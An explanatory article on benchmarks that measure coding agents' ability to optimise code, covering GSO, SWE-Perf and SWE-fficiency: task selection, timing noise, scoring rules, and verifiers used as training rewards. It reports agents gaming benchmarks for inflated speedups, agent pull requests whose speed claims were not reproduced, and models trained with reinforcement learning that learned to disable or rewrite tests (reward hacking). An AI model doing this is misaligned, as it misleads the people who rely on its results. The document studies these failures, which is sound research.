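SWE-Perf, by He and colleagues, measures performance with projects' existing unit tests. They collected 102,241 pull requests from the 12 projects in SWE-bench and ran the unit tests before and after each change that survived their filters, three times per version. They kept tests that passed on both versions, ran the changed code and became more than 30% faster on average. A stricter round with 20 timings per test left 140 tasks from nine projects. In the main agent setting, the agent gets the names of the functions the tests call, but not the tests, so that it can't strip the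 code down to what the tests need.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out commits that looked like optimisations and write performance tests for them. One such test uses llama-cpp, a program that runs language models, to generate replies for a dataset of chats. The researchers kept commits that brought a significant speedup on several tests, then removed weak or unreproducible tasks by hand. That left 102 tasks from 10 projects. About 60% of the tasks require changes to code in languages other than Python, such as C. The agent sees one performance test, and the evaluator also uses hidden ones.

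Ma and colleagues wrote the workloads for SWE-fficiency by hand. From 96,457 pull requests, they kept those that mentioned performance, changed no test files and changed code that an existing test runs. Two of the researchers spent about 200 hours writing workloads for the remaining 1,041, adapting the original developer's posted timing script where possible. The 498 pull requests that showed a reliable speedup became the benchmark. In one task from dask, a library for parallel computing, the workload stacks 10,000 arrays and looks up each one in turn, whereas a unit test would need only a few arrays to check that the lookup works.

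The average SWE-fficiency workload takes 4.47 seconds on the original code, compared with 0.28 seconds for a SWE-Perf test. SWE-fficiency checks correctness separately by running the project's own tests of the changed code, with a median of 7,723 tests per task.

It is less clear that people have to write the workloads. Ma and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write some, and 47% of these showed no significant speedup from the reference patch. The hand-written workload showed a larger speedup than the generated one in 76% of cases. But this comparison favors the hand-written workloads, because they had already passed a check for a significant speedup, and more than half of the 1,041 candidates had dropped out at that stage.

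### What the reference patch is for

A reference patch shows that the code can be made faster, and it serves as the performance requirement that the task otherwise lacks. GSO counts a patch as a success if it is correct and reaches 95% of the reference patch's speed, while SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup. SWE-Perf uses the reference patches only as a human result to compare with the agents' results.

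An agent's patch can outperform the human one. In one GSO task, the human developer added a simple check to code that reads image files, while OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the essential metadata instead of decompressing every frame. The work then grew linearly rather than quadratically with the file's length, so the agent's speedup was larger on longer files.

### The rules that admit a task

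Runtime varies even when the code doesn't change, because other programs compete for the processor and memory. Each benchmark therefore has a rule for deciding whether a reference patch really made the workload faster.

SWE-fficiency requires the average saving to exceed twice the standard deviation of the new runtimes:

$$\mu_{before} - \mu_{after} > 2\sigma_{after}$$

If a patch cuts the average from 10 seconds to 9 and the standard deviation afterwards is 0.3 seconds, the task qualifies because the gain is more than twice the standard deviation. A cut from 10 seconds to 9.9 also qualifies if the standard deviation is only 0.04 seconds. The rule compares the gain with the noise but sets no fixed minimum gain.

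According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GSO requires each selected test to show a speedup of at least 1.2, with 1.1 as a fallback for tasks with few tests. A speedup of 1.2 cuts runtime by about 17%.

The SWE-Perf rule accounts for both the size of a speedup and the noise in the runtimes. After a warm-up, SWE-Perf runs each test 20 times on both the old and new code and discards outliers. It then cuts all the old code's runtimes by 1%, then 2%, and so on. After each cut, it uses a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group of values tends to be higher than another, to see if the new code is still significantly faster (p < 0.1). The minimum gain, $\delta$, is the largest cut at which the new code is still significantly faster, and the test qualifies if $\delta$ is above 0.05.

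Suppose the old code takes between 0.98 and 1.02 seconds and the new code between 0.88 and 0.92. The true saving is 10%, and $\delta$ is about 0.09. If the timings vary five times as widely around the same averages, $\delta$ falls to about 0.07. Noisier timings therefore reduce the calculated gain, which is a sensible precaution.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
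| How researchers found them | A language model picked likely optimisations | Timing unit tests before and after each change | Keywords, unchanged tests and test coverage |
| Workload | Tests written by a language model | Existing unit tests | Scripts written by hand |
| What the agent gets | One performance test | Names of target functions | The workload script |
| Gain required | Speedup of 1.2 on each test | Minimum gain above 5% | More than two standard deviations |

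### How agents have scored

The first results were poor. In May 2025, no agent that Shetty and colleagues tested solved even 5% of GSO tasks in a single attempt. The best model, Claude 4, wrote correct patches for about 70% of the tasks, so most of its failures were working patches that weren't fast enough. In July 2025, the best agent on SWE-Perf achieved an average minimum gain of 2.26%, compared with 10.85% for the reference patches. Ma and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 on SWE-fficiency, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.225 of the expert speedup.

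GSO scores then rose quickly. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had 41.2% and GPT-5.2 had 27.5% on April 30, 2026. The same two models scored only 0.155 and 0.148 on SWE-fficiency, but a few very bad results weigh heavily in that benchmark's average. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference patch on the median task and beat it on 258 of the 498 tasks.

Better feedback can raise scores without a new model. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 a summary from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. The agent had up to five attempts, and after each patch it received a new profile, the measured speedup and any test failures. The agent matched the human patch on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-5.1 in the OpenHands scaffold. On 100 randomly chosen SWE-fficiency tasks, the rate rose from 26% to 74%.

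One GSO task is to speed up a function that replaces text in arrays in NumPy, a numerical library. About 80% of the function's runtime was spent creating objects one at a time in C code, which Python's standard profiler can't measure. The agent's first patches added shortcuts in Python. With profiler summaries, it then wrote a dedicated C routine and achieved a 5.87x speedup.

The larger rise on SWE-fficiency may partly come from how the benchmark measures success. The agent repeatedly optimises the script that the evaluator will time, and Deng and colleagues keep whichever patch runs it fastest. GSO also times hidden tests. However, its human patches have a median length of 140 lines, against 20 in SWE-fficiency, and far more of them change code outside Python, so GSO may simply be harder.

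Chen and colleagues also combined ten public submissions, taking the best patch for each task. On 384 of the 450 tasks whose reference patches had held up in their replay, at least one submission matched or beat the reference patch. All but one of the 450 had a correct submitted patch that was faster than the original code. These results are optimistic, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the ten agents to use, and choosing the fastest of ten measurements favours patches that ran fast by chance. Still, they suggest that few of these tasks are impossible for agents.

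### Replaying the reference patches

A score relative to a reference patch means little if that patch is faster on only one computer. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported rerunning the reference patches for all 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but used different generations of Intel and AMD chips, which Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. They ran three rounds on each type of machine, for a total of 12 replays per task.

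| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in every replay | Original admission rule met in every replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 (89%) | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 (34%) | 11 (8%) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 (94%) | 411 (83%) |

Very little of this is due to software that wouldn't run. Only six tasks had that problem, for example because a dependency was missing or one type of processor didn't support an instruction.

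The last column makes GSO look worse than it is. In 52 of its tasks, the reference patch was faster every time but failed the admission rule at least once. That rule requires a speedup of 1.2 on every selected test, so a single test that drops to 1.19 in one replay disqualifies the task. Those tasks still contain a real optimisation, though perhaps not a large one on every test.

Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict. A task with an independent 95% chance of meeting its rule in each replay would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may exclude usable tasks. But its strictness can't explain most of SWE-Perf's result, because about two-thirds of the benchmark's reference patches had at least one replay in which they weren't even faster than the original code.

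### Signal and noise

Chen and colleagues compared the size of each reference patch's effect (the signal) with how much it varied over the 12 replays (the noise). They expressed both as changes in runtime. A speedup of $s$ changes the runtime by

$$\frac{1}{s} - 1$$

so a speedup of 2 is a change of −50%.

| Benchmark | Median change in runtime | Median standard deviation | Noise divided by signal |
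|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.20% | 3.81 points | 0.07 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.41 points | 43 |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.04% | 2.41 points | 0.04 |

SWE-Perf's measurements varied the least of the three, but its typical reference patch made almost no difference to runtime. If a patch really cut runtime by 0.03% and the measurements were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, 51% of them would show the patch as faster and 49% as slower. GSO's typical gain is 14 times its standard deviation, so ordinary variation has practically no chance of hiding it.

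The ratio of 43 somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The SWE-Perf figure comes from the benchmark's own score, which is already reduced to account for noise, while the other two are plain changes in runtime, so the raw median change for SWE-Perf could be larger than 0.03%. But the count of 48 patches that were always faster doesn't have this problem, because Chen and colleagues define "faster" by comparing runtimes directly.

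They suggest that SWE-Perf's workloads are one likely cause, because its unit tests may barely use the code that the developer optimised. If a test spends a fraction $f$ of its time in that code, and a patch makes the code $k$ times as fast, the test's runtime falls by

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If the code being optimized takes up 2% of the runtime ($f = 0.02$), doubling its speed saves 1% of the runtime, and even a hundredfold speedup saves less than 2%. If it takes up 90% ($f = 0.9$), as it might in a workload written to measure that code, doubling its speed saves 45%. The data from He et al. are consistent with this, since the human patches achieved larger gains on tests that took longer to run.

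Weak workloads can't be the whole explanation, though. SWE-Perf included only tests that showed a minimum gain above 5%, so most of the gains must have been present in the original measurements and then disappeared. Some may have depended on the original machines, and others may never have been real. Among many thousands of tests, some will look faster by chance, and 20 timings in a row don't help if another program was slowing the machine throughout the run of the old code. When real gains are rare, these false gains make up a larger share of the tests that qualify.

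Accidental gains would also exaggerate the gap between people and agents, because He and colleagues selected tasks in which the human patch had performed well when measured, but didn't select the agents' patches this way. Part of the difference between 10.85% and 2.26% could therefore be luck that only the human patches benefited from.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by writing a dedicated workload for each of the 140 reference patches and timing the patches again. If large speedups appeared, the optimisations were real and the unit tests had failed to measure them. If not, the selection process had probably admitted many changes that never made the code much faster.

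Evaluators can also reduce the noise. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues install all the software before the timing starts, give each task its own processor cores and keep other work off them. They report that repeated runs on the same type of machine change a model's score by less than 0.5%. These steps make comparisons on one machine more reliable, but they don't show that a speedup will appear on another machine or that it is large enough to be useful.

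### What runtime leaves out

A faster patch may use more memory, because a common way to save time is to store results instead of computing them again. Shetty and colleagues list memory among the things that GSO doesn't measure. SWE-fficiency allows each task up to 16 gigabytes, so a patch that raised memory use from one gigabyte to ten would not be penalized if the workload ran faster. Ma and colleagues searched for pull requests that mentioned memory when they built SWE-fficiency, but their admission rule would have excluded any that saved memory without saving time.

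An average runtime can also hide tail latency, which is how long the slowest requests take. Suppose every request to a program takes 20 milliseconds. After a patch, 99% take 5 milliseconds, but 1% have to rebuild a cache and take 500. The average falls to 9.95 milliseconds, a speedup of about 2, even though one request in a hundred now takes 25 times as long as before. A workload that makes thousands of calls and records only the total time, like the dask example, would show the speedup but not the slow requests.

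A patch can also speed up the measured workload while slowing down other inputs. Ma and colleagues describe a NumPy change that made operations on small arrays faster but added overhead for large ones. A change to pandas, a data analysis library, fixed a slowdown on long tables but made short ones slower. The maintainers accepted both changes because they cared more about the inputs that became faster. GSO's hidden tests use the target function in several ways, so they can catch some of these slowdowns. SWE-fficiency times a single workload, and its correctness tests would still pass if everything else became slower.

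Such a trade can be worthwhile, depending on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a patch saves 0.3 microseconds on every small array and adds 100 microseconds on every large one. It saves time overall only if the program handles at least 334 small arrays for each large one. A benchmark that times only small arrays would show a speedup whatever the ratio.

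## When a performance check can block a solution

A maintainer may refuse a correct patch because it is too slow, and Lu and colleagues list performance as a possible blocker in FrontierCode. In their announcement, they don't explain how a blocker would measure performance, and none of the six kinds of check they describe involves timing. A maintainer could presumably write a timed test, or a command that returns an error if the program takes too long. Either would need a workload, a time limit and a way to handle noise in the timings.

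GSO (Shetty et al.) explicitly requires the agent's patch to reach at least 95% of the human patch's speed. If the human version takes 10 seconds, the agent's may take about 10.5. A correct patch that takes 11 seconds fails, even if the original code took a minute.

### The error rates of a 5% limit

Suppose a benchmark runs a submitted patch and the reference patch five times each, and rejects the submission if its average runtime is more than 5% longer. Suppose also that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4%. The standard error of the comparison is then about

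$$4\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 2.5\%$$

A patch exactly as fast as the reference fails only if chance makes it look more than 5% (about two standard errors) slower. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every patch, this happens 2.4% of the time. The table shows how often the check rejects patches with other slowdowns. The last column uses a different rule, which rejects a patch only if its measured slowdown is significantly above 5% (a one-sided test at the 5% level), which here means above 9.2%.

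| True slowdown | 5 runs each | 20 runs each | 5 runs each, significantly above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 7% | 79% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

More runs make the result more reliable for patches clearly above or below the limit, but a patch exactly at the limit always has an even chance of failing. The significance test rejects fewer patches near the limit, but it also passes more than a third of those that are 10% slower. A compromise that takes less compute is to time each failing patch again and reject it only if it fails both times. If the two measurements are independent, a harmless patch then fails 0.06% of the time, and a patch that is 10% slower still fails 95% of the time.

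The 4% is invented, but the resulting error of 2.5% is realistic because it is within the range of variation that Chen and colleagues found in their replays.

This arithmetic is also why GSO needs its 5% tolerance. If GSO required a patch to be at least as fast as the human one, an equally fast patch would fail about half the time.

Checking more workloads raises the chance of a false rejection, as adding checks does with other blockers. If a patch must stay within the limit on 20 workloads, and each has an independent 2.4% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 38%.

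### Errors that more runs don't remove

Repeating a measurement averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent difference between the conditions in which the two versions run. If the reference patch runs on a machine that is 6% faster, a harmless patch will look 6% slower on average. The check will wrongly reject it 65% of the time with five runs of each patch, and 96% of the time with 100.

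Such differences can come from details unrelated to the patch. *Merged, Not Measured* cites research in which changing the order in which a program's files were linked, or the size of its environment variables, was enough to turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. It also cites a study of benchmarks on cloud machines, where the standard deviation ranged from 0.03% to more than 100% of the average runtime. The researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only when they ran both versions on the same machine in random order.

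For its own measurements of merged patches, *Merged, Not Measured* ran each version 12 times, in the order old, new, new, old. This order cancels a steady drift in the machine's speed. If each run takes one second longer than the last, the two old runs are delayed by zero and three seconds and the two new runs by one and two, so each version is delayed by three seconds in total. Running the old version first every time would put most of the delay on the new code.

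To count as an improvement, a patch had to lower the median measurement by at least 5%, and the difference had to be statistically significant and not negligible compared with the spread of the runs. A blocking check could apply the same conditions to slowdowns, so that it wouldn't reject a patch for a slowdown that was consistent but tiny, or large but erratic.

### Slowdowns too large to be noise

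Some slow patches are so slow that none of this matters. The quadratic function from the first section needs on the order of $n^2$ operations to find repeated items. Sorting the list first and comparing neighbours takes on the order of $n \log_2 n$. With 100,000 items, the numbers are

$$n^2 = 10^{10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n\log_2 n \approx 1.7 \times 10^6$$

so the quadratic method needs about 6,000 times as many operations. Operations don't all take the same time, but even if those of the quadratic method were ten times as fast, it would still take 600 times as long. A check that rejected anything more than ten times slower than the reference patch would catch it on any ordinary machine, and 4% noise could never push a good patch over the limit.

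The workload has to be large enough, though. With 100 items, the ratio is only about 15, and program startup time may hide the difference completely.

The limit also has to be below the runtime of the slow code. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a pull request for the build tool rsbuild in which GitHub's Copilot agent added a test that allowed a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old, supposedly slow version took about 41 microseconds, so it passed the test too, and the test would have passed even if the function had become 2,000 times slower.

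A pull request for the scheduling program Cal.com has a better test. Its author, the coding agent Devin, reported that the running time fell from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and the test allows 2 seconds for up to 2,000 date ranges. The test would fail if the old algorithm returned. It would still pass if the new code became 28 times slower, but a tighter limit would make it more likely to fail on a busy machine.

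### Pass/fail compared with a graded score

A pass/fail rule loses information about patches close to the limit. Under GSO's rule, a correct patch that reaches 94% of the human version's speed gets no credit, while one that reaches 96% gets the same credit as one that is twice as fast as the human version. But the rule also limits how much any one task can lower the score. GSO has 102 tasks, so each failure lowers the score by 0.98 percentage points, however bad it is.

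Ma and colleagues chose a graded score for SWE-fficiency because they expected a percentage of tasks solved to stay near zero at first and then near 100%, with little room to compare models at either end. Each task gets a ratio $r_i$, which is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. They combine the ratios for the $N$ tasks with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{N}{\sum_i \dfrac{1}{\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}}$$

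A harmonic mean gives most weight to the lowest values. Shetty and colleagues use one too, but only to combine the speedups of tests within a task. In their example, a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, which looks excellent, while the harmonic mean is 0.2.

Across hundreds of tasks, the same property can let one result dominate. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks and gets the minimum of 0.001 on the other. Its score is

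$$\frac{498}{497 + 1000} \approx 0.33$$

instead of 1. If it had instead been ten times better than the expert on that last task, its score would have been 1.002.

A patch that breaks the tests counts as no change to the code, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. A wrong patch therefore gets 0.83 if the expert made the program 1.2 times as fast, but only 0.001 if the expert made it 1,000 times as fast. A correct patch that slows the program down scores below a wrong one. This is hard to defend for software that people use, because a maintainer can at least merge a correct patch.

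Chen and colleagues measured how much these extreme results affect the SWE-fficiency score. For each of the eight models they compared, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score's weight. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for a third of the weight. If the model had matched the expert on that task alone, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

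They then raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that the worst possible result lowers an agent's score about as much as the best possible result can raise it. The table shows the effect.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with a minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 |
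| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings order nine of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models differently. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency. With the higher minimum, the SWE-fficiency order differs from the GSO order in only three pairs, all among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

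The scoring rule explains only part of the disagreement between GSO and SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied a pass/fail rule like GSO's to the SWE-fficiency results, the two benchmarks still ranked six pairs of models differently, which suggests that their tasks favour different models. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, are only one task apart on GSO.

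Raising the minimum to 0.5 also has a disadvantage, because a patch that reaches half of the expert's speedup then scores the same as one that makes the program a thousand times slower. Chen and colleagues claim only that the ranking depends on the minimum, not that 0.5 is the right value. A benchmark could avoid the problem by rejecting severe slowdowns and using a graded score with a limited penalty for everything else.

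### Matching an expert is a demanding requirement

The benchmarks measure how well agents optimise code by comparing them with experts, so the speed of the expert's code is a reasonable target. But it is a poor requirement for merging a patch. If a function takes a minute and an agent's patch cuts that to 11 seconds, a maintainer would probably want the patch even if an expert could have cut it to 10.

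A pass/fail rule can hide how close a patch came to passing. Chen and colleagues found 66 stable tasks where no public submission matched the reference patch. The best submission for each task typically reached 85% of the reference speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency, and in 27 of these SWE-fficiency tasks it reached at least 90%. A rule that requires parity fails all these patches, while a slightly lower threshold would pass many of them.

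The original code is a better baseline if the task is to make something faster. A patch that brings no measurable gain has not done what the issue asked, so rejecting it is reasonable. But for a bug fix, the original code can be too fast a baseline, because correct code sometimes has to do more work. Django's secure password check deliberately takes longer than the insecure version that agents wrote. The reference patch also does the necessary work, so a bug fix that is far slower than the reference is more likely to be badly written.

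### Counting work instead of timing it

An evaluator can avoid some of the noise by counting the processor instructions a program executes, using a tool such as Valgrind. This count usually varies much less between runs than the runtime does, because other programs on the machine don't add to it. An evaluator could therefore detect a 1% increase in instructions that a few timed runs would miss.

Two programs can execute the same number of instructions and take very different times. A program that jumps around in memory spends longer waiting for data than one that reads it in order. A program that divides its work among eight processor cores may finish sooner even though it executes more instructions in total. Instruction counts also change with the compiler and the type of processor, so they are best for comparing two versions of a program in the same environment.

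Counts of larger operations are often easier to interpret. Suppose a web page shows 100 orders and fetches the customer for each one with a separate database query. The page makes 101 queries, while a better version makes two. A test that allows at most five queries would reject the slow version every time, on any machine. *Merged, Not Measured* describes one agent's patch that cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27, and another that cut the number of times a chart redrew itself by a factor of 37.

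A count can also improve while the program gets worse. One agent's patch made a terminal program send 75% fewer updates when they came in bursts, but the display froze for four seconds when updates came in a steady stream. A count can be too narrow as well. When Copilot added a cache for a user's name to the program GitButler, its test called the function twice and checked that only one request went out. It didn't check whether the page with many branches, which had prompted the patch, made fewer requests. The maintainer closed the pull request because the query system already had a cache.

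Measuring how the runtime grows is useful when nobody knows what the right runtime is. If a program takes $T(n)$ for $n$ items and $T(2n)$ for twice as many, then

$$k = \log_2 \frac{T(2n)}{T(n)}$$

is about 1 if the work grows in proportion to the input and 2 if it is quadratic. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 items makes a quadratic program take four times as long and an $n\log_2 n$ program about 2.1 times as long, a difference much larger than the 2.5% error in the earlier example. Both measurements come from the same machine, so its overall speed cancels out.

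This check can't detect a program that is 50 times slower at every input size, and its result is meaningless if the inputs are too small. It can also favour code that is worse for the project. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a simple search with a binary search. The new version was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys, but 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's own test. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many keys people usually store.

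### How projects treat claims about speed

Ordinary software projects seem to block few changes because of a performance measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study that found that only 16% of 111 Java projects with performance tests used a proper benchmarking framework. Another study, of ten Java and Go projects, found that the performance tests took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours to run, too long to repeat for every proposed change.

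Slowdowns are also common in accepted code. According to a third study it cites, 19.6% of the examined changes to the data-processing system Hadoop and 67.4% of those to the library RxJava made at least one thing significantly slower. A blocker that allowed no slowdown anywhere would have rejected about two-thirds of the RxJava changes. The developers may not have noticed these slowdowns, but such a blocker would be much stricter than the standard they applied.

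*Merged, Not Measured* mainly covers 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents submitted to 582 GitHub projects. The projects merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes they had decided on. They gave no reason for 61% of the rejections, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections. Fixes that included a performance test or benchmark were merged no more often than fixes without one.

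The project's history was a much better predictor of acceptance. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. For many of the accepted fixes, the person who ran the agent also merged its work, so these rates don't measure independent review.

The researchers reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. They counted a claim as reproduced if the fix brought at least half of the claimed gain, so a fix described as doubling the speed had to reach a speedup of 1.5. Six of the 23 claims were reproduced, 4 were partly reproduced and 13 weren't. Six of the fixes behind those 13 claims made the program slower, by anywhere from 18% to a factor of 80. A limit of ten times the old runtime would have caught only two of these six.

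However, each version ran just three times, and in 16 cases an AI agent had to build the workload. Some of the fixes might have performed better on the workloads their authors intended. There is also no evidence that maintainers rejected the fixes for being slow.

The researchers tested the 30 merged fixes more carefully, with three workload sizes and 12 runs of each version. Eighteen of the fixes produced a real gain that matched the claimed figure where there was one. The two success rates can't be compared because the researchers chose the samples differently and used different standards.

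The merged fixes show why a performance blocker needs good correctness tests beside it. In 14 of the 30 fixes, generated tests found a change in behaviour that the description didn't mention. For instance, the fast binary search in java-util failed to find a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order. The fixes' own tests also rarely detected the slow code. Of the 28 cases where these tests could run on the old code, they passed in 17 and failed for a reason connected with performance in only two.

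### Speedups that exist only in the benchmark

A measured speedup can be misleading even without measurement noise. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of a model and a coding agent on 12 deliberately slow C programs. The agents had to make each program faster and pass hidden correctness tests. Some reported speedups were so large that the researchers inspected how the agents had achieved them.

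They found seven results in which the agent had exploited something specific to the benchmark, such as how the evaluation used the program, instead of making the program faster in general. The three initial speedups they list for these cases all exceed 100, while no verified speedup in the benchmark reached 24. Passing the hidden tests was therefore not enough to show that an optimisation was real.

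Cui and colleagues discarded one result and repeated the other six tasks with explicit rules against such shortcuts. The agents then achieved real speedups of more than 10× in three tasks and between 1.0× and 1.2× in the other three. An exploited benchmark can therefore hide whether agents are able to achieve a large real speedup or almost none.

It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut, because engineers also adapt programs to the data they expect. Cui and colleagues suggest replacing the benchmark's data with equivalent data and checking whether the improvement remains. A single expert reviewed the suspicious results but not every run, so there may have been more cases, and some judgments were debatable. Ma and colleagues' evaluation software also rejects patches that detect when they are being timed or that reuse results between timed runs.

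Agents gain less from such tricks when a performance check only rejects slow patches than when the score rises with every increase in speed. An agent can still cheat to get under the limit, but a further hundredfold speedup doesn't improve its score.

### When to reject and when to lower the score

Rejecting a patch for its speed is defensible if maintainers would refuse it for that reason and the measurement leaves little doubt. In practice, this requires the following:

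- The workload represents how people use the program, including a realistic input size.
- The limit comes from an actual requirement or from a slowdown that the project's maintainers agree is unacceptable. An expert's best result is not such a requirement.
- Good patches run well below the limit and bad ones well above it. The author can confirm this by timing the reference patch, a different good solution and a deliberately slow one on every type of machine the evaluator uses.
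- The evaluator runs the versions it compares on the same machine in alternating order, and repeats any measurement that would lead to a rejection.
- The correctness tests cover inputs like those in the workload, so that a patch can't become fast by giving wrong answers.

If the maintainers care about the number of queries or other operations itself, a check can limit that number instead of the running time, and the limit can be much stricter.

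If any of these conditions is missing, speed should affect only the score. That applies to most differences of a few per cent, to patches that run faster by using more memory, and to patches that speed up some inputs and slow down others. The speed score should have a lower limit so that one bad task can't decide a model's rank. In a benchmark of mergeability, it should probably also stop rising once the patch is as fast as the reference, so that extra speed can't make up for unreadable code.

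In the earlier rubric for removing repeated items, exceeding the one-second limit can safely block a solution, because the quadratic version takes 50 times that long. A version that is 7% slower than the fast one should lose at most one point.

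## What models learn from the verifier that rewards them

A check that rejects slow patches changes a model's benchmark score, and if developers use it as a training reward, it also changes the code the model writes afterwards. The model then produces more of whatever the check accepts, including any bad solutions.

### How a verdict changes the model

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt $i$ gets an advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

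$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, that comparing outputs with each other reduces the need for a separate model to estimate how good each one is.

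Suppose the task is to write a function that removes repeated items from a list. The tests check only the two short lists in the task description, and they call the function `unique`, a name the description doesn't mention. Six attempts might do as follows:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and readable | 1 | +1 |
| Correct but quadratic | 1 | +1 |
| Stores the answers for the two example lists | 1 | +1 |
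| Fast and readable, but named `dedupe` | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes on every input | 0 | −1 |
| Empty file | 0 | −1 |

Training encourages fast code, slow code and fake solutions equally when they all pass the tests. It also discourages a good function with an unexpected name as strongly as an empty file when both fail. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour.

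If all six attempts pass, every reward equals the average, so training changes nothing. A model that reliably passes a task therefore learns nothing more from it, however slow or untidy its solutions are.

The same happens if all six fail, so a test that no attempt can pass wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. Faulty tests do harm when some attempts pass and others fail, because they then separate the attempts by the wrong feature.

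To remove faulty tasks before training, the Qwen Team had an agent explore each task's repository and judge whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Judging the tests was harder, and the best version of the agent reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81% for this on tasks that people had labelled. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved, so a pass rate of zero is weak evidence that a task is hard.

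### A controlled test of exploitation

It is usually hard to measure how often a trained model exploits its tests, because there is no perfect check to compare them with. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one answer is 3 × 7 + 5.

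One Python file contains the problem and another contains the test, and the model may change both. It can pass by solving the problem, by replacing it with an easier one, or by disabling the test. The reward depends on whether the test passes, plus a small term for formatting. The researchers separately check each answer against the original problem, but never use this check in training. They count it as a hack when the test passes but the answer is wrong.

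Of eight models with up to about eight billion parameters, only two learned to hack the test from reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic, so models don't always learn to exploit a weak test.

The researchers then added a step that many developers use before reinforcement learning. They trained the models on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them, or roughly 190. Several models that had not hacked before then began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, which the researchers think may reflect differences in its earlier training.

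For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than in any other condition. This is good evidence that the cheating examples caused the hacking. The weak test had first let those examples into the training data and then rewarded the model for imitating them.

Khalifa and colleagues tried to suppress the hacking with penalties too. An honest pass earned 1, a failure 0 and a hack $1-p$, where $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, it earns $q$ on average, so it pays better than a hack only if

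$$q > 1 - p$$

With a penalty of 0.25 for hacking, the model has to succeed more than 75% of the time before honest attempts earn more reward than hacking, and a penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%. Larger penalties worked better, although all of them kept hacking below 20%. Instructions not to change the tests suppressed hacking faster but made the model worse at arithmetic. With the stricter wording, the share of correct answers fell to zero.

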